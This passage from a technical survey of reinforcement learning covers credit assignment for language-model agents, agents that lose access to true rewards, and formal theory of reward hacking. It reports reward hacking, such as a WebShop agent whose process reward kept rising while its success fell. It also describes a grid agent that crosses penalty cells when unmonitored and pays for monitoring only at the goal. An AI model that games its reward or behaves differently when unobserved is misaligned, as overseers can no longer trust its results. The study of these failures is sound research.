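| 3 | Selects size M and buys: 0.25 → 0.75, reward 1.10 | Buys without selecting a size: 0.75 → 0.25, reward −1.10 |
| Total | ln 6 = 1.79 | ln ¼ = −1.39 |
| Predicted chance of success | 6/7, or 86% | 1/5, or 20% |

The losses are −ln(6/7) = 0.15 and −ln(4/5) = 0.22. If the first attempt had failed, its loss would have been 1.95, and training would have lowered the ratios in all three turns. But across many attempts, the agent opens the first result in both successes and failures, so the increases and decreases in the ratio for that action tend to cancel.

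Yuan and colleagues tested their implicit rewards by using them to pick the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems. This gave better solutions than picking with their version of Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by sampling many continuations from it. Collecting those labels took 38.8 times as much computation as training the outcome model, and adding them to the implicit model did not improve it further. However, solving these problems involves no environment, and choosing among 64 finished solutions exploits a reward model's errors much less than training a policy on it does.

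### From PRIME to iStar

PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards; Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses these rewards to train a policy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that was later extended, describes how PRIME updates the reward model on the outcomes of each new batch of attempts. PRIME then combines the token rewards with the outcome scores into one advantage, using the other attempts at the same task as the baseline. It was designed for tasks with a single response, such as a mathematics problem.

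Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, adapt the idea to agents that take many turns. Their method, iStar, rewards whole turns instead of tokens, and it trains the reward model on pairs of attempts at the same task. The loss for a better attempt τ⁺ and a worse attempt τ⁻ is

−ln σ( R_φ(τ⁺) − R_φ(τ⁻) ).

In the shirt example, the difference is ln 24, so the model gives the successful attempt a 96 per cent chance of being better, and the loss is 0.04. This loss requires only a ranking of the attempts, so it also works when the outcome is a judge's rating instead of a clear success or failure.

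Policy and reward model train in alternation:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at each task, and a checker or judge sorts them into better and worse ones.
2. The reward model trains on pairs of these attempts.
3. The reward model scores each turn by its log-ratio to the policy that made the attempts.
4. The policy trains on a combination of the turn scores and the outcomes. The updated policy becomes the reference model for the next round.

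The combined advantage for a turn is A_E + α · A_S. The episode advantage A_E is the difference between the attempt's outcome and the average outcome of the eight attempts, divided by the standard deviation of those outcomes. The step advantage A_S normalizes the turn's reward in the same way, using the average and standard deviation over all turns in the eight attempts. Liu and colleagues set α to 1.

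For example, if four of eight attempts succeed, A_E is +1 for the successes and −1 for the failures. A turn in a successful attempt whose proxy reward is 1.5 standard deviations below average gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat it. If all eight attempts fail, A_E is zero, but dividing by the standard deviation keeps A_S at its usual size. The proxy reward alone then determines the update, unless the program skips such groups. Jia and colleagues' proof that advantages can serve as process rewards concerns the advantages of a fixed policy, so it doesn't cover this combination, which uses rescaled estimates from a model that keeps changing.

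### iStar's results

Besides WebShop, Liu and colleagues used VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can get stuck permanently, and SOTOPIA, in which agents with private goals hold conversations and GPT-4o rates how fully each achieved its goal. The table shows success rates for agents with 7 billion parameters, averaged over three seeds.

| Training | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
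|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 14.1% |
| GRPO, outcomes only | 80.1% | 85.6% |
| RLOO, outcomes only | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| PRIME | 81.5% | – |
| GiGPO | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% | 91.7% |

GiGPO assigns credit to each turn without a reward model, by comparing actions taken in the same state across different attempts. Most of the improvement over the untrained agent comes from training on outcome rewards alone. iStar adds 9.1 points to RLOO in WebShop and 5.4 in VisualSokoban. In WebShop, iStar leads GiGPO by only 2.4 points, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 3.9.

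In SOTOPIA's hard scenarios, Liu and colleagues' method raised the average rating over GRPO from 7.92 to 8.06 when the agent talked to a copy of itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. Ratings are on a scale from 0 to 10, and Liu and colleagues report these gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points as 14 and 48 per cent. The 0.14-point gain is about the size of the variation between seeds.

A further experiment, with one seed, removed parts of the method:

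| Version | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, outcomes only | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| With the puzzle's own step rewards | – | 87.5% |
| Turn rewards added to the outcome before computing advantages | 81.3% | 88.3% |
| Token rewards instead of turn rewards | 82.0% | 89.1% |
| Full iStar | 89.1% | 93.0% |

The learned rewards worked better than the puzzle's own, which are +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing it off, and −0.1 for every step. A push that traps a box in a corner makes success impossible but receives only the usual −0.1, whereas an estimate of the advantage can penalize it immediately. The learned rewards worked even though the reward model for this puzzle was a text-only language model, which had to judge moves from what the agent wrote about the picture.

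These comparisons give each method the same number of attempts, but not the same amount of computation. iStar also trains a reward model, which is a second language model about the same size as the policy, and Liu and colleagues do not report how much computation this adds. In WebShop, iStar reached RLOO's score in about half as many training steps, so it saves computation there if the reward model less than doubles the computation per step. That is plausible because the reward model scores and learns from existing text and does not generate more.

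### Token rewards fluctuate while turn scores settle

In WebShop, PRIME at first improved about as fast as iStar, but then stalled and fluctuated sharply. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its token-level rewards. Wang, Chen and colleagues examine such rewards more closely in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (March 2026). They trained agents to tutor students in mathematics, help people write documents and give medical recommendations. Another language model played the user, whose goal was hidden from the agent. For example, a student would reveal only part of the problem until the tutor asked for the rest.

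Wang and colleagues tracked the rewards for a fixed set of 400 conversations during training. In one tutoring conversation, the rewards for words such as "with" and "please" rose and fell between training steps. When they summed the rewards within each turn, the first turn, where the tutor could clarify what was missing, ranked highest from step 20 onward. Across all 400 conversations, the ranking of turns settled quickly, much faster than the ranking of tokens.

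Three human experts also picked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations. The turn scores matched 47 of these 64 choices, whereas random guesses would match 16 on average. This suggests that the scores measure how good a turn looks to a person, which may differ from how much the turn changed the outcome.

Even the totals were only moderately consistent with the outcomes. Within groups of attempts at the same task, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) settled between 0.5 and 0.75. Without ties, a value of 0.5 means that the model puts a quarter of all pairs in the wrong order. The scale of the totals also drifted during training. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a normalized version, which uses the turn scores only to divide up the true outcome. If the score of turn k is R_k, its share is

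exp(R_k/η) / [exp(R_1/η) + … + exp(R_K/η)],

where K is the number of turns and η controls how unequal the shares are. In the successful shirt purchase, with η = 1, the three turns get 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 of the outcome. The shares always add up to the true score, so a failed attempt with a score of 0 earns nothing however good its turns look to the reward model.

The table shows performance on each task with RLOO. The measures are accuracy for tutoring, overlap with a target text for writing, and a judge's score for medical recommendations, all out of 100.

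| How the outcome becomes a training signal | Tutoring | Writing | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole outcome for every token | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Random split among turns | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| PRIME's token rewards | 29.8 | 41.0 | 61.4 |
| Turn rewards | 29.1 | 44.6 | 68.4 |
| Normalized turn rewards | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

The training objective also included a small penalty for length. With this penalty counted, the turn rewards improved tutoring too, but only because the agent used 580 tokens instead of 1,440, while its accuracy stayed the same. PRIME did worse than training on outcomes alone in seven of nine comparisons with the length penalty and in four of nine without it. It did worse on medical recommendations with all three training algorithms.

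### Segment rewards favour the last steps

*HISR* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assigns rewards to units larger than turns. GPT-4o divides each attempt into segments that correspond to sub-goals, such as finding a bowl or cleaning it. A small network on top of a language model predicts a reward for each segment, and is trained by least squares to fit the sum of these rewards to the outcome. The method is return decomposition with segments in place of steps, and does not use log-ratios.

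In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the model gave 66.3 per cent of the reward to the later part of an attempt. In one task, the agent had to clean a bowl and put it in the fridge. Picking up the bowl earned 0.118, cleaning it earned 0.132, and putting it in the fridge earned 0.681, although the task requires all three. Lu and colleagues suggest that later segments get more because they are closer to completion. The cause is probably explaining away, as in RUDDER, because the network has read the whole attempt by the time it reaches the last segment.

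To correct this, Lu and colleagues train a hindsight model to predict a missing action from everything before and after it. They compare the probability this model gives the action with the probability given by the policy, which uses only what came before. If the action is much more likely in hindsight, its segment gets a larger share of the reward. In the example, the shares changed to 0.205, 0.167 and 0.589. However, the correction measures how predictable an action is, not how useful it was, so a mistake can also get a larger share if the agent's later attempts to undo it make it easy to infer.

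The full method succeeded in 83.6 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 73.9 per cent for PPO rewarded only for outcomes. It succeeded in 80.6 per cent without the hindsight correction and in 82.1 per cent with turns instead of segments. These differences are small given that the results have no error estimates. The comparison with PPO does not isolate the effect of credit assignment, because the method also requires GPT-4o and a hindsight model and adds a reward for actions that the environment can execute.

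### Reward-swap optimization

In *RSPO*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a WebShop agent with GRPO on learned process rewards alone. They fitted a reward for each turn by least squares, so that the rewards in an attempt add up to its outcome. The agent's success rate rose at first and then fell, while its average process reward kept rising, which is reward hacking in the sense used here.

Their response, reward-swap policy optimization (RSPO), uses the process rewards only to find new behaviour:

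1. A copy of the agent trains on the process rewards for three steps.
2. The copy attempts some tasks. The program stores these attempts with their true outcomes in place of the process rewards.
3. The original agent trains for three steps on true outcomes. Seven eighths of its data are its own attempts, and the rest are the highest-scoring stored ones.
4. The cycle repeats with a fresh copy of the updated agent.

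An error in the process rewards can waste attempts, but it can't make a failed attempt count as a success. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RSPO raised GRPO's success rate from 65.1 to 70.6 per cent in WebShop and from 69.0 to 74.7 per cent in ALFWorld. Gains were generally smaller with a 7-billion-parameter model, perhaps because the larger model already finds more varied solutions.

Plain GRPO is not an equal-compute baseline for RSPO, because the 150 steps counted for each exclude the training of RSPO's copy. A better control is a version of RSPO that differs only in training the copy on outcomes instead of process rewards. It reached 64.1 per cent in WebShop, which suggests that the extra training did not help by itself and that the process rewards account for the 6.5-point difference. The evidence is not conclusive, because there were only three seeds and the standard deviations exceeded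 4 points. The control also does not account for the compute used to train the reward model. Still, of the experiments in this section, it comes closest to comparing process rewards with outcomes alone at equal compute.

How RSPO selects stored attempts matters even more. When the program picked them at random instead of by score, the success rate fell to 12.8 per cent. Liu, Guo and colleagues explain that most early attempts were failures, and that learning from another agent's failures made training unstable.

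### Other ways to assign credit, and how well researchers test them

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, and 56 of them propose a new way to assign credit. The table shows some alternatives to implicit rewards.

| Approach | How it judges a turn | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations (VinePPO) | Average score of new attempts from that point | Restoring the environment to that point |
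| Matching states (GiGPO) | Comparison with other actions in the same state | States that recur across attempts |
| Learned critic (AgentPRM) | Change in a learned value function | Accurate value estimates |
| Privileged critic (SWEET-RL) | Critic that sees the correct answer during training | Information the agent lacks |
| Hindsight and counterfactual methods (HCAPO, C3) | A language model considers what other turns might have led to | Reliable judgement by that model |
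| Information gain (IGPO) | Change in the log of the predicted chance of success | A good predictor of success |

Partial observability can make credit impossible to determine from text logs. Zhang proves this with a small example, and the same reasoning applies to a log that omits whether a file was locked. Suppose the agent used tool A whenever the file was locked and tool B whenever it was not, and every attempt succeeded. The log would be the same whether A works on all files and B fails on locked ones, or B works on all files and A fails on unlocked ones. A is the better tool in the first case and the worse one in the second. To find out which case holds, someone has to restore the environment and try the other tool. Only 10 of the 42 papers that Zhang examined in detail propose a mechanism that explicitly addresses partial observability.

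Of those 42 papers, 40 compare their method with one that gives every part of an attempt the same credit. But only 19 fully match the model, data and budget, 10 repeat the training to measure uncertainty, and half report no measure of uncertainty. Zhang's classification of what each method requires can also mislead, because it lists iStar and the turn-level method of Wang and colleagues as needing no auxiliary model, although each trains a second language model alongside the policy.

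Results from different papers are also hard to compare because the baselines vary so much. PPO trained only on outcome rewards reaches an average WebShop score of 62.1 in the experiments of Lu and colleagues and 86.6 in those of Liu and colleagues, who used a different model and training procedure. This 24.5-point gap is much larger than the gain either group reports over its own PPO baseline.

According to Zhang, no paper has systematically determined whether a fixed amount of computation is better used for many attempts with one score each or for fewer attempts with finer credit assignment. Zhang conjectures that finer credit assignment becomes more worthwhile as tasks get longer. This fits with Emadi's critical horizon, beyond which final outcomes provide almost no information about an early step. But most existing tests involve 5 to 30 turns, whereas software-engineering agents often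 take 50 to 100 or more.

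## Experiments in which the true reward is no longer observed

Most of the agents described so far could get another true score from the environment, but some agents lose that option. The loss matters if the agent keeps learning, plans by comparing rewards, or has to choose its next action according to what it has already earned. An agent that only has to follow a fixed policy usually needs no rewards.

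Often the reward depends on equipment that exists only during training. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, cite robots that learned to fold clothes and handle fluids with the help of thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers. The robots act on ordinary images, but computing the reward requires the extra sensors. In other cases the reward remains available but is hard to obtain. Satici and Roberts (2025), in *Reducing Reward Dependence in RL Through Adaptive Confidence Discounting*, give the example of a simulated disease outbreak, where taking an action is easy but evaluating it requires extensive computation.

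### Monitored MDPs

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this situation as two linked processes. The environment has a state, actions and a reward rᵉ. The monitor has its own state, actions and reward rᵐ, which can represent a penalty for being observed. At each step the agent sees both states, chooses both actions, and receives rᵐ and either rᵉ or the symbol ⊥, which means "no reward observed". It tries to maximize the discounted sum of rᵉ + rᵐ, including every rᵉ it doesn't see.

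Suppose a household robot spills water while its owner is out, and the floor dries before the owner returns. In a monitored MDP, the penalty for the spill still counts even though the owner never noticed it.

A missing reward (⊥) also differs from a sparse one because it gives no information about the action, as a reward of 0 would. Parisi and colleagues demonstrated the difference in a 3 × 3 grid where the goal gives a reward of 1, some cells give −10, and asking to be monitored gives −0.2 per step.

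| Treatment of a missing reward | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | Cross the penalty cells unmonitored, then pay to be monitored at the goal |
| Skip the update | Ask to be monitored at every step |
| Use a reward model's prediction | Avoid the penalty cells and reach the goal without asking |

The first policy results from counting ⊥ as 0. With monitoring, the agent receives −10.2 at a penalty cell and 0.8 at the goal, while without monitoring it counts both as 0.

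The reward model here is a table of the average observed reward for each environment state and action. It leaves out the monitor's state, so a reward observed while the owner was home also applies when the owner is away. Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent can learn an optimal policy if the states and actions are finite, the agent can get from any joint state to any other, the reward for each environment state and action is sometimes observable, and the monitor never reports a false reward.

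### Planning for the worst when a reward is never observable

If the agent can never observe some reward, its data may not determine the best policy. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* resolves this pessimistically, by assuming the lowest possible value for every reward that stays hidden. In its illustration, one path leads to a snake, another to gold, and a third to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, but the agent never learns which. A cautious agent therefore chooses the gold, even if the third path leads to the treasure.

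At the start, however, the agent has not observed any rewards, and pessimism could stop it from trying actions whose rewards it could observe. The algorithm therefore alternates between pursuing reward and exploring to observe rewards. It converges to the best worst-case policy in a polynomial number of steps, and it outperformed an earlier algorithm on four dozen small benchmarks.

This guarantee can make the robot too cautious. Suppose a monitor covers only the left half of a room. The algorithm would assign the lowest possible reward to every action in the right half, including standing still, so the robot would stay out of it even if the plants there were the same as those on the left.

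### Generalizing to unmonitored plants

In a 2025 study, revised in August 2026, Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested the opposite approach, in which a neural network predicts hidden rewards from similar observed ones. Their watering robot moves around a 10 × 10 grid with eight plants and sees an 11 × 11 window centred on itself, so it usually sees only part of the room. The reward is 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for watering the floor. The reward model trains only on steps where the reward is observed, and a deep Q-network learns from its predictions.

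In the first environment, the robot can ask to be monitored at any step, for a penalty of 0.2. A robot with the reward model soon stopped asking and came close to the optimal return. A robot that counted missing rewards as 0 kept asking at every step, and one that skipped updates when the reward was missing asked whenever it watered a plant. The environment has more than 10²¹ states, so a table of rewards would have been impractical.

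In the half-room environment, only the left half is monitored, so the robot never observed a reward on the right. It still watered plants properly on both sides and earned similar rewards on each. It succeeded because the plants follow the same rule everywhere, but it could not have confirmed this from its data. A room in which watering on the right was harmful would have produced the same data.

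That rule does not hold in the third environment. Cacti stand only in the unmonitored half, and watering one gives a reward of −1. The robot watered them about as often as it watered plants, even though the two have different codes in its input. In the monitored half, watering a dry plant always gave a reward of 1, so "water whatever is dry" fits the data as well as "water dry plants but not cacti".

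Mohammedalamen and Bowling measure this overgeneralization by dividing the model's mean squared error on unmonitored steps by its error on monitored ones. The ratio was 1.004 in the half-room and about 2 billion with the cacti. The cactus ratio is a poor measure of how serious the mistake was. If the model predicts 1 for watering a cactus and the truth is −1, the squared error is 4, so a monitored error of two billionths would produce a ratio of 2 billion. An even smaller monitored error would raise the ratio without changing the robot's behaviour. The reported margin of error for the cactus ratio is also more than 30,000 times the ratio.

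### A cautious variant

The fourth environment, the botanical garden, has ordinary plants and cacti in both halves, plus unfamiliar plants in the unmonitored half. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The cautious method repeatedly draws ten of these models and averages the k lowest predictions. Suppose nine models predict 0.5 for watering an unfamiliar plant and one predicts −1. With k = 10 the result is 0.35 and the robot waters the plant, but with k = 1 the result is −1 and it does not.

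The table shows how many times the robot watered each type of plant per episode, averaged over 30 seeds. The full counts come from the Mohammedalamen and Bowling preprint.

| Plant | One reward model | k = 10 (plain average) | k = 5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| Unfamiliar type most often watered | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

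The single-model robot hardly ever watered the other four unfamiliar types. For the type in the table, about 85 per cent of the reduction from 4.01 to 0.75 comes from averaging many models, and the rest from caution. The figure of 4.01 is uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 0.81 to 8.02). A drawback of caution is that the robot watered ordinary plants in the unmonitored half about 12 per cent less often with k = 1 than with the plain average.

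The method works only if the models disagree. If all ten wrongly predict 0.5, the lowest prediction is also 0.5. Training the models on the same monitored data can produce such shared errors. The cacti in the third environment would have been a good test of this, but the published results for the cautious variant cover only the botanical garden.

In the preprint, longer training also made the robot worse. After about 6 million steps in the first environment, its return fell and it resumed asking to be monitored. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect that the networks had lost some of their ability to learn, but did not establish the cause.

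### Asking for the true reward only when unsure

If true rewards are hard to obtain but still available, an agent can request them selectively. In Satici and Roberts's method, the agent estimates its confidence in its next action and in the predicted reward, then takes the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18. The agent requests the true reward when the result is 0.25 or less, and otherwise trains on the predicted reward.

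Agents that relied on confidence alone often stopped asking for the true reward too early. In a task where a robot arm pushes a block, their success rate stayed below 20 per cent. The most reliable version divides the confidence by 1 + n, where n is the number of steps since the last true reward. The table shows how many true rewards the median run of this version needed to reach its best performance.

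| Task | Standard agent | Selective agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching a key and opening a lock | 226,000 | 123,000 |
| Pushing a block | 961,000 | 216,000 |
| Parking a car | 431,000 | 101,000 |

Final scores were similar. Because of the division by 1 + n, the agent requests a reward at least every fourth step even when fully confident, and the savings in the last two tasks are close to that limit. Much of the saving in those tasks may therefore come from the schedule rather than the confidence estimates. The estimates did help in the key task, where a control with constant confidence needed more rewards (180,000).

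The experiments don't show how long an agent can manage without any true rewards, because this version never goes more than three steps without one. In the key task, the agent failed to learn when Satici and Roberts enlarged the reward model, apparently because the model overfitted to early rewards and became overconfident, which led to too few requests for new ones.

### A caregiver who leaves

*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) studies an agent that stops receiving rewards. The agent represents a child whose caregiver rewards some behaviour and later leaves. While the caregiver is present, the agent trains an internal social reward model to predict the caregiver's rewards. After the caregiver leaves, the agent continues to learn, using the model's output in place of those rewards.

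Without such a model, the agent unlearned the behaviour once the rewards stopped, as happens when an agent counts missing rewards as 0. If the estimated value of an action is 1, and each update moves it a tenth of the way towards the latest reward, ten updates with no reward reduce it to 0.35 and fifty reduce it to 0.005. The internal model prevented this loss by continuing to supply rewards.

Freezing the policy would also preserve the behaviour, but the agent could not learn anything new. An internal reward model can still guide learning in an unfamiliar task. In the simulations, a model trained on a task with one block also worked in a task with five. In a setting with several agents, an internal reward model preserved behaviour that benefited others.

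Internalization could also be incomplete. When the internal model was trained on only a twelfth of the data, the agent found behaviour that the model rewarded but the caregiver would not have. Unlike the agent in the room with the lamp, this agent could not use new scores to correct its model, because the caregiver was gone. The simulations measure behaviour, so they do not establish whether the internal model amounts to a goal of the agent's own.

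No published replication appears to exist. A related paper, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), extends the idea to other agents' hidden rewards. Each agent fits a model to its own rewards, applies it to what it sees another agent do, and uses the predicted reward to take the other agent into account. The model predicts what the first agent would have received in the same situation, so it estimates the other agent's reward only if both have the same reward function.

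### When the mean reward is the wrong memory

Vamplew and Foale describe a case in which the agent needs rewards after deployment even though it has stopped learning. The reward is a pair of numbers, one for each of two objectives, and the utility of an episode is the smaller of the two totals. The agent first chooses between two routes:

- On the risky route, it receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, then chooses to add either (4, 0) or (0, 4).
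- On the safe route, its total is always (3, 3).

An agent that sees its first reward can always choose the complementary second one, for a total of (4, 4) and a utility of 4. An agent that doesn't see it chooses wrongly half the time and ends with (8, 0) or (0, 8), which has a utility of 0. Its average utility is 2, so it does better on the safe route, which has a utility of 3.

Suppose the agent trains with true rewards but has only a reward model after deployment. A model that predicts the average outcome, as one fitted by least squares would, gives (2, 2) for the first step of the risky route. This never matches the actual reward, and the agent cannot tell from it which reward to add to its running total. The agent also never encountered a running total of (2, 2) in training, so its policy may respond unpredictably.

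| Rewards used in training | Rewards used after deployment | Route chosen | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Risky | 4 |
| True | Model | Risky | 2 |
| Model | Model | Safe | 3 |

Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training the agent on the model's rewards from the start if the true rewards will be unavailable later. The agent then learns that the risky route leads to a predicted total of (6, 2) or (2, 6), with a utility of 2, and takes the safe route.

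The recommendation works in this example, but it can fail in others because the utility of an average may exceed the average utility. Suppose the risky route ended after its first reward and the safe route earned (1, 1). The risky route's true utility would always be 0, but the model's prediction of (2, 2) has a utility of 2, so an agent trained on the model would choose the risky route over the safe one, which has a utility of 1. A better approach is to score training episodes with the true rewards while hiding those rewards from the policy. Vamplew and Foale suggest adapting such methods, which use privileged information during training, as future work.

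The problem does not arise in a fully deterministic environment, where a good model can predict the actual reward. It also does not arise if the only nonzero reward comes at the end, because then no earlier reward can affect a choice.

### From small environments to larger systems

The (2, 2) example holds for models of any size, because no network can recover which reward occurred if nothing in the agent's input reveals it. The cactus result could depend on the model, because the input does distinguish cacti from plants. A larger model that already had information about cactus care might leave cacti dry without ever observing a penalty. The grid experiment therefore shows that the failure can happen, but it doesn't measure how often to expect it elsewhere. Likewise, the fraction of a twelfth in the caregiver simulation is not a threshold for other tasks.

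Larger systems already use fixed reward models in similar ways. *Cortex 2.0* (2026) describes industrial robots whose reward model learns from records of real operations, including measured progress, risk and task endings. The developers then freeze the model and use it to score the robots' plans. Training on real data is an advantage, but the model must still extrapolate to faults missing from those records, as the watering robot's model did.

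Optimizing a language model further against a reward model can also lower its performance. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model's rating from its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between training steps 320 and 460, while its rating from a separate reference judge fell from 803 to 502. The two scales are not comparable, and the reference judge does not directly measure quality as people see it.

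How long a reward model remains usable may depend on how it was made. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies on reward functions that had been corrected with human feedback in a repair phase. Most continued to perform well, but in a glucose-monitoring task the policy deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had in the repair phase. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as in that phase.

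## When optimizing the proxy lowers the true reward

The WebShop agent trained only on process rewards and the agent that had internalized a caregiver's rewards from too little data both learned behaviour that the proxy rewarded and the true reward did not. Theorems show that optimizing almost any imperfect proxy can lower the true reward. Whether this happens in training, and how much true reward is lost, depends on the environment and on how far the policy moves from the data.

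### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a property of two reward functions, which here are the true reward and the proxy. For a given environment and set of policies, the pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′),

where J is the expected return. Otherwise the pair is unhackable. Their example is a robot that cleans any combination of three rooms and earns a separate reward for each.

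| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | – |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | – |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone |

The "No" in the top row holds only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose one policy cleans just the attic, with probability ½, and another always cleans just the kitchen. The attic policy has a true return of ½ and a proxy return of ½, while the kitchen policy has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so that pair of rewards is hackable.

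Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, a change of policy that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward. Their theorem applies if the set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ from it only slightly. Two rewards are unhackable if no change of policy within the set raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. If both expected returns vary across the set, the rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies in the same order. The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state–action pair, with the rewards as weights. Unless the two rewards are equivalent, some small change in these visit frequencies raises one return and lowers the other, and an open set contains a policy that makes this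 change. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because those sets also contain open sets.

For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. To find one, they gradually change the true reward until two policies it ranked differently become tied. The resulting proxy no longer distinguishes those two policies, but it does not reverse the order of any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. The condition rules out sets of two policies, for example, because two points always lie on a line. If the true reward distinguishes the two policies, a proxy that also does so ranks them either in the same order, which makes it equivalent,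 or in the opposite order, which makes it hackable.

The finite theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but not that fitting a model to scores would find it. Training usually adjusts action probabilities continuously, so the theorem for open sets is more relevant. Both theorems assume a finite environment with a visible state. A short task with a hidden state, such as the corridor, fits this assumption if the whole history serves as the state.

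### Why a single reversal is a strict test

Under this definition, the two-step task in which the agent loses 0.01 by going right counts as much as the room where it touches the lamp ten times and earns nothing. The definition also doesn't account for how likely training is to reach the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". As evidence of how often hacking occurs, they cite Pan and colleagues (2022), who built proxies by hand for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

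The definition is also symmetric, so a policy with a low proxy return and a very high true return makes a pair hackable. Such a policy is often harmless because an agent is unlikely to find it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Simple policies of this kind are more worrying because an agent may find them early in training. Developers would then see a high true reward and trust the proxy, but further optimization would lower the true reward.

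Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals smaller than some ε, or weighting each reversal by the probability that it occurs in training. The weighting would require a theory of which policies training passes through, which nobody has for deep networks. They conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and therefore unsafe to optimize, and recommend using them only to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating it before deployment. The theorem supports the claim that learned rewards are hackable, but it does not by itself show that optimizing them is unsafe, because that depends on the size and likelihood of the loss.

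### Exploitable world models

An agent that trains on simulated episodes can misjudge policies even with a perfect reward function, because its world model may predict the wrong next states. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two transition models exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if they rank two of the policies in opposite orders. This definition is the same as that of a hackable pair of reward functions, but with transition models in place of the reward functions.

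The proof for rewards does not extend to world models because return is a linear function of the rewards but not of the transition probabilities, where one error changes all the later states. The paper instead compares how returns in the world model and the real environment respond to small changes in the policy. If some small change raises one return and lowers the other, the two models rank the old and new policies in opposite orders. If no such change exists at any policy in an open set, the paper proves that the two models rank all policies identically. On any set of policies that contains an open set, a world model is therefore exploitable unless it is equivalent to the real environment or gives every policy the same return. The proof uses only the two return functions, so it also covers an agent whose world model and reward model are both wrong.

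For finite sets of policies, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy do not guarantee an unexploitable world model. The paper leaves open whether any simple conditions would.

The paper also proves that every exploitable pair of world models has a matching hackable pair of rewards. This result doesn't show that the agent's own reward model is hackable, because the proof constructs a new reward from how often the two policies visit each state–action pair in the real environment. The converse of the result is false. Suppose the true reward is 1 for action A, the proxy reward is 1 for action B, and neither depends on the state. These rewards are hackable, but no world model is exploitable, because the next state doesn't affect the return.

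Small reversals may be tolerable, so the paper also asks when a world model can rule out large ones. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the world model assigns to the wrong next states, for any state and action. No two policies can then have a reversal of more than ε in both models if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H(ε, δ) = ½ · [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ].

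For ε = 1, this safe horizon is 11 steps at δ = 0.01 and 101 steps at δ = 0.0001, so planning about ten times as far requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. Dreamer 4's effective horizon of about 333 steps would require a δ of about 0.000009. The formula describes the worst case, and Dreamer 4 improved its policy without this guarantee.

A similar calculation for a reward model gives a longer horizon. If the predicted reward is within η of the true reward for every state and action, reversals larger than ε are impossible up to an effective horizon of ε/η, or 100 steps for ε = 1 and η = 0.01. But fitting a model to episode scores limits only the error in the totals, so this per-step bound may not hold.

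### When a useful step becomes the goal

A proxy can fail badly even if its only mistake is to reward something useful. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, demonstrate this with three states:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to move on reaches the intermediate state with probability ε and otherwise remains where it is.
- In the intermediate state, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
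- At the goal, the reward is M. The agent then returns to the common state.

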